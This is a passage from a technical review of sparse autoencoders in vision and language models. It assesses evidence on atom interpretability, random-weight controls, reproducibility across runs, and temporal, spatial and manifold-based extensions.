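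### One factor or several

Geng and colleagues found examples of both kinds of reuse in ResNet-50. One neuron often responds to the beaks of jays, vultures and kites. Another responds to fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular.

To find what a neuron responds to, the search blurred parts of the image until the neuron's value fell below a threshold. This succeeded for 90% of the ResNet-50 neurons tested, but blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same size succeeded for 81%. The successful regions typically covered almost half the image. The search result is therefore fairly weak evidence that the neuron responds to the ears in particular.

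Examining the final layer cannot answer the question, because that layer receives only a single number from the neuron. Fox ears and church tops that produce the same number therefore have the same effect on every score. If the network processes them differently, the difference is in how earlier layers compute that number.

*QPM* hypothesizes that a neuron would have one meaning among similar classes but could have an unrelated meaning for very different classes. For example, a cowbird neuron might also respond to part of a truck. A picture of a truck would then raise the cowbird score, but the other four cowbird neurons would stay low, so the mistake would have little effect on the classification. Training would then do little to separate the two meanings. If this is right, checking a neuron on several bird species is weak evidence of how it responds to trucks.

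Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared the classes that activate an atom with WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that includes the ImageNet classes. They took the smallest WordNet category containing all the classes that activate the atom, and calculated

coverage = classes that activate the atom / ImageNet classes in that category.

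An atom active for both killer whales and grey whales, the only two whale classes, has a coverage of 1. If it is also active for submarines, the smallest category containing all three is far broader, and the coverage falls almost to zero.

In DINOv2, an image encoder trained without class labels, 479 of the 491,520 SAE atoms across its 40 layers had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of 61,440 neurons. The matched groups of classes included woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. High coverage is good evidence that an atom's classes belong together, but only about one atom in a thousand had it.

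Low coverage is much less informative. A perfect "wheel" atom would respond to cars, bicycles and wheelbarrows but not to boats, and would score badly because WordNet does not group objects by their parts. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes two atoms from one SAE. One responds mainly to gull-like birds, and the other responds to a head and throat pattern across more varied classes. The gull atom would fit WordNet's groups better, but the head and throat atom is closer to a factor shared between classes.

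A stronger test would be to find the direction in an earlier layer that raises the neuron's value on foxes, then remove that direction from the activations for churches. The neuron's value on churches should fall if it detects pointed shapes in general, but hardly change if it combines separate detectors for ears and steeples. Removing random directions of similar strength would show how much of any fall comes from disturbing the network.

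Editing images would be easier. Wong and colleagues added water by hand to photographs of other things, which changed the sparse classifier's prediction to "snorkel". For the fox and church neuron, one could add a pointed shape made of neither fur nor stone. A strong response would be evidence for a single factor, but a weak one would be inconclusive because the neuron might need a more realistic shape.

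## Sparse dictionaries tested on real language models

Nobody knows a language model's factors in advance, so researchers judge its dictionaries by indirect signs. One of the oldest is whether people can tell what a dimension or an atom stands for.

### Readable dimensions

In the word-intrusion task, a person sees several words that score highly on one dimension of a set of word vectors, plus one word that scores low on it, and tries to spot the odd one out. This is easy if the dimension stands for something like "fruit". *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) compared sparse word vectors with vectors from singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA. People found the odd word 46% of the time with the SVD vectors and 92% with the sparse ones. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*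 (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) converted existing dense word vectors into sparse ones, and accuracy on the task rose from 57% to 71%.

SVD chooses its axes by variance, so there was little reason to expect them to be readable. The second comparison is more informative because its sparse vectors were derived from the dense ones and held no new information about the words, so the improvement came from a better choice of axes. Both results support sparsity as a way to find readable axes, but neither comparison tested whether a language model uses them.

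In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied SAEs to small language models, as did Bricken and co-workers at Anthropic. The two groups found atoms for subjects such as DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of Anthropic's were ever active. Shi and colleagues stress that these figures are dictionary sizes, not counts of factors.

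Because there were so many atoms, researchers used language models to describe and score them. But readable examples are weak evidence by themselves. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and co-workers, who looked at the texts that most strongly activated single neurons and random directions in a language model. They found coherent patterns about as often for the random directions as for the neurons.

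### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues' experiments on untrained networks extend this check to whole SAEs. They replaced each weight matrix in the Pythia language models with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, in some versions leaving the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back unchanged. They also tested the models with their original weights from before training. As a control, they kept a trained model but gave it a new random vector every time a token occurred, so two occurrences of "the" had different vectors.

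The description score measured how well a language model could predict, from an atom's description alone, whether highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the atom. The trained and randomised versions of the largest model scored about the same, but the control scored close to chance.

The control suggests that the score reflects a consistent relationship between text and activations, which doesn't require training. Even a random network turns the same token into similar activations each time, and an atom that responds to one token is easy to describe.

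In a more direct test of sparsity, Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on GloVe word vectors and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The word vectors were easier to reconstruct from a sparse code, but their advantage over the noise was smaller than that of artificial data made from sparse factors. Passing either set through a small random network made it easier to reconstruct sparsely. Good sparse reconstruction therefore does not by itself show that training gave a network sparse factors.

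Trained and random networks are easier to tell apart when the researcher has a definite list of properties to look for. Shi and colleagues describe Karvonen and co-workers' study of a language model trained on chess moves, where the position of every piece is known. The coverage score measures how well the best single atom identifies each property of the board, and the board score measures how well the most precise atoms together predict the position.

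| | Coverage | Board score |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear readouts on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs found some of the information the model had learned, but much less than was linearly readable. In the first layer, where the model has little information about the board, the board score was 0.52 because many pieces were still on their starting squares. Excluding those squares as a control reduced the score to 0.01.

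### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic study came up earlier, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE trains.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
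- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each atom responds to stay random, while the atoms and thresholds train.

They trained on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Each dictionary had 32 times as many atoms as the layer had dimensions. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma:

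| | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The description score was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, although the paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the restricted versions. Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the restricted versions match trained SAEs, but they use the best restricted version for each measure. No single version did that well on every measure; the frozen decoder, for example, came close on probing with one atom but was far behind on editing.

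They also tested the differences statistically, across all three layers and two SAE designs. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-atom probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons are not good evidence that the versions are equal, because each had only three training runs. Chanin estimates that two single scores for one-atom probing must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that.

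The right control also depends on the score. Description and probing scores use only the coefficients, as Chanin's shuffled SAE illustrated. The versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, so their results show that a code can be readable without meaningful atom directions, but not that it can be readable without learning. The frozen encoder is a fairer control for these scores, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its atoms having a description score above 0.7. Editing also uses the atoms, and freezing them lowered the editing score from 0.72 to 0.55.

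The soft-frozen decoder is also not completely random. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an atom has almost no chance of pointing exactly along a given factor, but it can lean strongly towards one.

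The experiments also included stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, an atom's component in a new direction can be at most about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Because the score stays this high when most of each atom is random, it is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's factors.

This is a problem for the scores more than for the sparsity assumption. All four versions worked on the same activations, so any sparse factors in the model were available to all of them. If a dictionary that almost certainly lacks the right directions scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score can't show whether the trained one found them or whether there were any to find. Korznikov and colleagues also fault the evaluation metrics.

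The survey by Shi and colleagues is the closest thing to a published reply. They note that all three baselines still learn something, and that editing scores on the other two layers were close to 0.5 for every version, including ordinary SAEs. Only layer 12 therefore gives an informative comparison for editing.

They also cite a test from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) in which SAEs with frozen random atoms did perform markedly worse than trained ones. The language model GPT-2 small reads sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The test measures whether changing a few coefficients has the same effect as inserting the activation from a sentence with different names.

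A more recent comparison had a similar result. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE codes to match terms, for example between biomedical vocabularies, and gives rare atoms more weight. On the biomedical tasks, a trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than a random encoder with the same number of atoms, on a scale where 1 means the correct match always comes first. The random encoder did worse than the plain activations on every task. Part of the gap may come from how the paper set the random encoder's threshold. Both encoders had a similar average number of active atoms, over 120, but half of the random encoder's codes had 50 or fewer.

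### Sparse codes against ordinary probes

If atoms match the concepts people care about, they should make those concepts easier to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had made the front page. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary probes used the activation itself, while SAE probes used the coefficients of the 16 or 128 atoms whose averages differed most between the two answers.

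An SAE probe uses fewer inputs, which should help most when training data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled some examples. They also tested probes on text that differed from the training text, such as text in another language.

With ordinary, scarce or unbalanced training data, they tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods. For each task, the researcher would keep whichever method did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average result on new data was slightly worse than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either. With wrong labels or changed text, they compared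 an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again did worse on average.

An atom can be narrower than its description. For example, an atom for "living room" almost perfectly identified English sentences containing the phrase. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the atom did only a little better than chance because it did not respond to the French phrase.

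Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar advantage, but only against weak baselines. Their SAE probes normally used the last token of each text and beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes instead used each atom's highest value anywhere in the text, that figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

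These results are a good reason to expect little from current SAEs as detectors, but they are weaker evidence about sparsity. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activation, so it can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true factors might give a probe only a mild advantage. They also found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that many public SAEs are too sparse.

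### Different dictionaries from the same data

If the activations determined a unique set of sparse factors and SAEs reliably found it, two training runs should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the atoms in each pair of SAEs to maximise average similarity, once comparing encoder weights and once comparing atom directions. An atom counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

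In dictionaries of about 33,000 atoms trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the atoms were shared. In dictionaries of 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This percentage fell slowly with more runs and seemed to be levelling off above zero.

The unshared atoms had lower description scores on average, but some were very clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher with a single SAE would therefore miss some readable atoms that another run would have found. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and higher L0, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

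Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a universal list of the model's features. That seems right for these SAEs. But in Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, some methods failed to find the factors even though the data determined them, and those methods also tended to disagree between runs. So SAEs could disagree even if the model has unique sparse factors, because they may fail to find them.

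Some atoms change between runs much more than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each atom, they counted how many of the other runs contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75% of runs, but most atoms were far from it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% average is not directly comparable with the 42% figure, because the model, the layer and the definition of a match all differ.

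Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable atoms for every stable one, to make up for unstable atoms being active less often. Removing the unstable atoms still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable atoms mentioned word fragments about 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable atoms, which more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

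Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable atoms of different runs fill much the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. This resembles the problem with Gaussian factors, where the data determine a space but not the directions in it. It could happen if some concepts take up several dimensions, which an SAE can divide in many ways. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising.

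One proposed remedy restricts where atoms can be. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, worked with image models, where they found the same problem. For TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs was only about 0.5. In their design, each atom is a weighted average of real activations:

Dᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, with every wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢⱼ = 1, summed over the activations xⱼ.

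An archetypal SAE requires every atom to lie within the convex hull of the data, whereas an ordinary SAE can place atoms in directions that no activation comes near. This constraint makes the dictionaries from different training runs much more alike. Reported results show stability similar to that of older dictionary methods, and a relaxed version that lets atoms lie slightly outside the hull also matches ordinary SAEs in reconstruction.

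The restriction assumes that each factor's direction can be written as a weighted average of activations. Suppose every image with wheels also has windows, so the activations are (1,1) for buses and (0,1) for houses. Every weighted average of these has a second coordinate of 1, so no atom can point along the wheel axis (1,0). An ordinary SAE with an offset could still use that direction, because it is the difference between a bus and a house. K-means is stable too, and stability that comes from restricting the atoms is weaker evidence of real factors than agreement without such a restriction.

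Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates and used those that had reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so at least in GPT-2 the atoms that vary between runs are mostly dispensable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changes the SAE itself. It allows coefficients of either sign, adds a penalty meant to improve the geometry of the dictionary and uses an encoder that works in several steps. It also compares the codes from different runs as well as the atoms, which is useful because two similar dictionaries can still give different explanations of the same text.

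### Whether the model uses a few factors at a time

A dictionary could come out the same in every run and still describe structure that the model doesn't use. If a model uses sparse factors, removing everything except the few active factors should leave its output almost unchanged. Changing one active factor should also have the effect its meaning suggests across many different texts, and changes of the same size in random directions should not have that effect.

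A successful readout can't replace these interventions. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and co-workers that every combination of the form "A and B" can be read from the activations of suitable random one-layer networks. A combination can therefore be readable even if the network hasn't learned it and doesn't use it.

An SAE can also make the first prediction look better supported than it is. Inactive atoms have a coefficient of zero, so removing them never changes the model's output. A proper test removes the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the active atoms leave out, and measures how much the output changes.

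Shi and colleagues describe a study by Marks and co-workers in which about 100 atoms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to their subjects. About 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. This is good evidence that atoms describe what the model uses more compactly than neurons do. But the researchers left the reconstruction errors in place, and removing those errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the model relied on more than the active atoms.

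Conversely, many atoms can describe something that hardly affects the output. Braun and co-workers compared an ordinary SAE with one trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations. The ordinary SAE used a cluster of 593 atoms for one direction in which activations varied a lot, and the other SAE used two. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other texts barely changed the output, except at the first token. Training SAEs to preserve only the predictions did not settle which atoms were right either, because different runs again gave different atoms.

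Bushnaq and co-workers (2026) looked for sparsely used components in a language model's weights instead of its activations. They split the weights of a four-layer model into 38,912 simple components and trained a second system to mark which ones matter for each token. The rest should be removable in any combination. When they varied the number of available components from half to four times 38,912, the number the model used stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. By contrast, in transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a layer's computation, the number of active units grew with dictionary size.

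The count stayed the same when the method had room for more components, as one would expect if the number came from the model. However, the components did not fully pass the removal test, because a 320-step search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

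## Dependence between factors across time, space and continuous concepts

Besides sparsity, a standard SAE assumes that the codes of different tokens or image patches are independent, because its loss adds up a separate term for each one. The L1 penalty similarly treats factors as independent. The SAE also assumes that each factor is a single direction.

The independence prior allows an SAE to use the same atom for neighbouring tokens but doesn't favour it. Suppose a dictionary has two almost interchangeable tennis atoms. The SAE could use one for a whole headline about Wimbledon or switch between the two from word to word, and the loss would be the same. If it switched, a researcher looking at either atom would see a tennis factor that turns on and off for no apparent reason.

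### Tokens in a text

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues write the assumption as

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T),

where z_t is now the whole code for token t. Every term has the same form, so the prior also implies that the five-hundredth token of a text typically has as many active factors as the first. A TopK SAE makes this exact, since it uses K atoms everywhere.

They checked both parts of the assumption on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To estimate how many factors each position needs, they took activations at the same position in many different texts, scaled them to length one and computed

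effective dimension = 1 / average of (x · x′)² over pairs of texts.

If the activations spread evenly over 50 directions at right angles, the average is 1/50 and the measure gives 50. The measure rose steadily with token position, but stayed nearly constant when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each text. They conclude that later tokens need more factors. That doesn't quite follow, because the measure compares different texts. If every text had one active factor, drawn at random from 50, the measure would also be 50, although the true L0 would be 1. The measure may rise partly because texts have more in common after three words than after three hundred.

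The evidence against independence is more direct. Weighted sums of the previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. A random 500-dimensional subspace would account for about 22% of the variance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 12% in Llama's 4,096. Activations from an unrelated text would probably account for more than that, because activations from all texts vary mostly along some of the same directions, but 80% is still a lot. The similarity between a token and those 5 to 20 places earlier also changed with position, so the dependence varies within a text.

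They also prove that a tight limit on active atoms breaks up smooth structure. If the activations near some point vary in more dimensions than the SAE has active atoms, the SAE can reconstruct them with low error only by using different sets of atoms for nearby activations. This is another possible cause of feature splitting.

### A predictable part and a novel part

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in two:

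x_t ≈ D p_t + D n_t.

An attention layer computes the predictable code p_t as a weighted average of codes derived from earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes the novel code n_t from the rest of the activation. The sparsity and independence assumptions now apply only to n_t. p_t describes the part of the current activation that earlier tokens can supply. It isn't a forecast made before the token arrives, because the attention weights depend on the current activation.

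On web text, this method and a BatchTopK SAE each explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length, but alone it explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. This may be because the predictable part consists largely of the average activation, which an ordinary SAE represents in its offset.

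It does contain more than that, though. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of scene, and they subtracted the average code before comparing tokens. Predictable codes were much more similar within a scene than between scenes, while novel codes and SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. In another test, they separated the activations for stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, and compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each part with the pattern in the codes. A score of 1 would mean identical patterns:

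| | Ordinary SAEs | Predictable code | Novel code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly changing part | 0.35–0.37 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Quickly changing part | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

This contrast comes partly from the method itself, because a weighted average of earlier codes tends to change slowly whatever the model does, as would a plain running average of the activations.

The same problem affects a test on garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. The predictable codes for subject and verb were about as similar in these sentences as in unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat", whereas the similarity between their SAE codes changed a lot. *Priors in Time* treats this as a sign that the predictable code reflects the correct parse, but a code that hardly changes from word to word could give the same result.

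An intervention provides better evidence than the similarity scores because it tests what the model uses. The researchers placed familiar words such as "apple" and "car" on a small graph and gave the model a list of 500 words produced by a random walk on it. After seeing enough of the list, the model predicts words that could come next in the walk. The predictable codes reproduced the layout of the graph, while SAE codes did so only partially. When the researchers replaced the last token's position in this layout with that of another node, the model's predictions changed as expected from the graph for only four of the nine nodes. None of the other codes allowed such an edit.

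The independence assumption may also suit some layers better than others. In a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the novel part eventually accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model discards context it no longer needs as it gets closer to predicting the next token. If so, ordinary SAEs fit late layers better than middle ones.

### Neighbouring image patches

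In a photograph, a patch of sky usually has more sky beside it. In their work on the independence prior, Mencattini and colleagues prove that the standard loss doesn't take this into account. The loss adds up a separate error and sparsity penalty for each patch, so shuffling the patches together with their codes only reorders the terms, and the total is the same for a photograph and its scrambled version.

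This matters mainly if the network's activations preserve the spatial structure, so they tested for that in DINOv2, using 256 patches per image. They predicted each patch's activation from its neighbours, and then from the same number of random patches in the same image. The neighbours explained more of the variance, so the dependence doesn't come only from being in the same image. In every layer, nearby patches also had more similar activations than distant ones. Some of this similarity may reflect position in the frame rather than content, because averaging the activations at each position over many images still produced a recognisable map of the grid.

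Their Markov-field linear representation hypothesis keeps the usual conditions but writes the code of patch i as sᵢ + rᵢ. The smooth code sᵢ describes content that continues into neighbouring patches, and the local code rᵢ describes edges and small objects. Alongside the sparsity costs, the prior adds a spatial penalty proportional to

Σ (‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²) + κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖²,

where the first sum covers neighbouring pairs and the second covers all patches. The constant κ is just large enough to keep the penalty from becoming negative. With only two patches, κ is 2, and for a single factor the penalty simplifies to

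(s₁ − s₂)² + (r₁ + r₂)².

A factor with strength 1 in both patches adds nothing to the penalty as part of the smooth code and 4 as part of the local code. A factor with strength 1 in only one patch adds 1 in either code. With this penalty, scrambling the patches generally changes the loss.

Spatial-SAE is an SAE trained with this penalty. On real activations, it estimates a patch's smooth code using only the surrounding patches, then encodes the remainder in a local code. A street lamp one patch wide tends to be encoded locally because the surrounding patches don't show it.

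Mencattini and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial 16-by-16 grids, in which some factors formed smooth regions and others formed small clumps. They used 60 settings with five random seeds each, giving 300 matched comparisons for each of four SAE designs. Spatial-SAE recovered the factors better in an average of 288 of the 300 comparisons per design. It did better in every comparison for TopK and BatchTopK, nearly all for JumpReLU and about 86% for ReLU.

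These numbers overstate what the spatial penalty contributes, because Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the standard SAE received only their sum. In a wider set of 159 TopK configurations, a model with the separated data but no spatial penalty had a higher F1 than the standard SAE in 98%. Adding a weak penalty improved F1 further in 91%, and adding a strong one improved it in 79%. The penalty helps, with gains of up to 6.9 percentage points in one set of experiments, but most of the 288 wins would probably have occurred without it.

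Nobody can hand an SAE the separated parts of real activations, so the tests on DINOv2 are fairer. They used ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have labelled every region. For each class, such as "sky" or "staircase", the matching score takes the atom whose active patches best fit the labelled regions and divides its F1 by that of a linear readout. With 16 active atoms per patch, the results were:

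| | Variance explained, standard | Variance explained, spatial | Matching score, standard | Matching score, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.4% | 52.4% | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| BatchTopK | 69.2% | 52.4% | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| JumpReLU | 52.2% | 41.4% | 52.1 | 56.7 |
| ReLU | 53.7% | 39.1% | 50.5 | 55.5 |

For TopK, the unexplained share of the variance rises from 30% to 48%, although Mencattini and colleagues call the loss in reconstruction modest. Adding the penalty to an otherwise identical two-part model lowered the explained variance by a median of only 5.5 points, so much of the loss seems to come from the rest of the design. The loss is largest for detail that changes from patch to patch, where Mencattini and colleagues expect few concepts. These results do not show whether DINOv2 uses that detail.

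The size of the improvement depends on whether one compares the models at equal sparsity or at equal reconstruction error. With 256 active atoms per patch, the TopK version of Spatial-SAE explained 69.1% of the variance and had a matching score of 57.3, almost the same as the standard SAE with 16 active atoms. The TopK version therefore matches the labels better at equal sparsity, but not at equal reconstruction error. The JumpReLU version keeps a small advantage at equal error.

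The matching score is also higher for smooth activation maps, because most labelled regions are continuous. But smoothing can't be the whole explanation, since a version with a single smoothed code scored about 6 points lower than the two-part version. A language model also rated each atom's seven strongest images without being told which SAE the atom came from. It rated Spatial-SAE's atoms as more consistent in meaning for all four designs, which smoother maps would not obviously cause.

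### Concepts that vary continuously

Time and space concern relations between codes. The remaining assumption, that a factor is a single direction, concerns each activation by itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues replace the direction with a manifold:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few manifolds that are active.

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and fᵢ maps it into activation space. The activation for a text about a warm Tuesday might be the sum of a point on a temperature manifold and a point on a day-of-the-week manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

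The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. An SAE could represent such a circle in several ways:

- Capture: the same small group of atoms is active for every day, and their coefficients change from day to day.
- Tiling: each atom is active on one stretch of the circle, such as Tuesday.
- Dilution: several overlapping atoms are active at each point, and the circle as a whole uses many more atoms than it has dimensions.

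The paper counts dilution as a messy kind of tiling and calls the clean kind shattering.

Sparsity encourages tiling because, with a large enough dictionary, tiling gives a small error with few active atoms. For example, if twelve atoms are spaced evenly around a circle and only the nearest one is active (an L0 of 1), the average squared error is about 2% of the squared radius. Capture removes that error but usually needs two active atoms.

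Non-negative coefficients make capture even harder. Two atoms at right angles with non-negative coefficients can reach only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. An offset could shift the whole circle into the quadrant they cover, but only if the concept were present in every activation. Otherwise the SAE needs at least three atoms. The paper's theorem avoids the problem by assuming an idealised encoder that allows negative coefficients. The theorem guarantees capture when the reconstruction error is small, some group of k atoms spans the manifold's k dimensions, and the atoms satisfy the overlap bound from compressed sensing.

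Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and helices, placed at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of points on 4 of the manifolds. The TopK SAEs had 512 atoms, with the number of active atoms set between 3 and 25. The researchers measured how well each manifold could be reconstructed using only as many atoms as it has dimensions. Reconstruction was best with about 4 active atoms. Having fewer active atoms made unrelated manifolds share them, and having many more caused dilution, in which redundant atoms responded to every point.

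The peak is oddly low. The manifolds average 2.6 dimensions, so capturing four at once should take about ten coefficients, but an SAE with 4 active atoms has only one per manifold. The best SAEs therefore probably fell some way short of full capture. The test also involves little superposition, since the 48 manifolds take up about 126 dimensions in total and could fit into 128 without overlapping.

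### Manifolds in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B by applying PCA to last-token activations, mostly from prompts in which one quantity varied, such as "They are {age} years old". The days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and colours a bowl-like surface. The paper lists five of its nine concepts, including temperature and age, as lines or one-dimensional ranges. If such a line is straight, a single direction can represent it, so these five concepts are weaker evidence against the linear representation hypothesis than the circle and the helix.

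They then tested whether the model uses these positions. For temperature, they divided the range into bins, computed the average activation of each bin and moved a prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly. This is good evidence that position along the manifold affects the output. Testing whether the curve itself matters would require comparing this path with a straight one from the coldest average to the hottest.

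No SAE they examined captured these manifolds. They trained five designs on the same layer and added atoms one by one to see how many each manifold needed. Reconstruction kept improving as the number of atoms rose well past the manifold's number of dimensions, which they classify as dilution.

The atoms for years look more like a sensible set of shared factors than a fragmented concept. Most SAEs had atoms for the last digit of the year, each active once every ten years, and other atoms for the decade. Ten digit atoms and about twenty decade atoms could cover the 199 years in the test. That is far more atoms than a helix has dimensions, but each would apply to many years.

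### Groups of atoms that belong together

If a concept needs several atoms, a researcher has to find out which ones. Atom directions are a poor guide, because atoms that capture a manifold together may be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues use co-activation instead. They set sᵢ to 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the Ising model from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

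The term hᵢ accounts for how often an atom is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two atoms depend on each other after accounting for all the other atoms. J is positive between atoms that capture a manifold together and negative between atoms that tile it, because the Wednesday atom, for example, is usually inactive when the Tuesday atom is active. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative values. A standard algorithm then searches for groups of atoms with strong links of either sign.

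On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds best with roughly 8 to 16 active atoms. A very small test on Llama compared five similarity measures using nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three concepts clearly, but the similarity of atom directions did not. Without labels, the method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

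Two factors can be strongly linked without sharing a manifold. Tennis and Wimbledon, for example, may be separate factors that often occur together, and taking the other atoms into account doesn't remove a direct link between them. "Mammal" and "fish" would have a negative link simply because they exclude each other. The paper describes recovering groups after training as "a workaround, not a solution".

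### The geometric reply to critics

Bhalla and colleagues use this picture to answer several criticisms of SAEs. They argue that many negative results come from interpreting single directions when the right unit is a group of atoms. In their account, dictionaries from different training runs disagree because many tilings of the same manifold are equally good. Steering with a single atom works badly because it pushes the activation off the manifold, and single atoms are hard to describe because only the group has a clear meaning.

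The argument about steering makes sense geometrically. If Wednesday is at (1, 0) on a circle around the origin, adding an atom that points along (0, 1) with strength 1 gives (1, 1), which is 41% farther from the centre than any real day. But the steering experiment on Llama moved between average activations found with PCA, so it is evidence for the manifolds but not for the groups of atoms. The obvious next test is to compare steering with a group of atoms to steering with single atoms from the same SAE, using changes of equal size.

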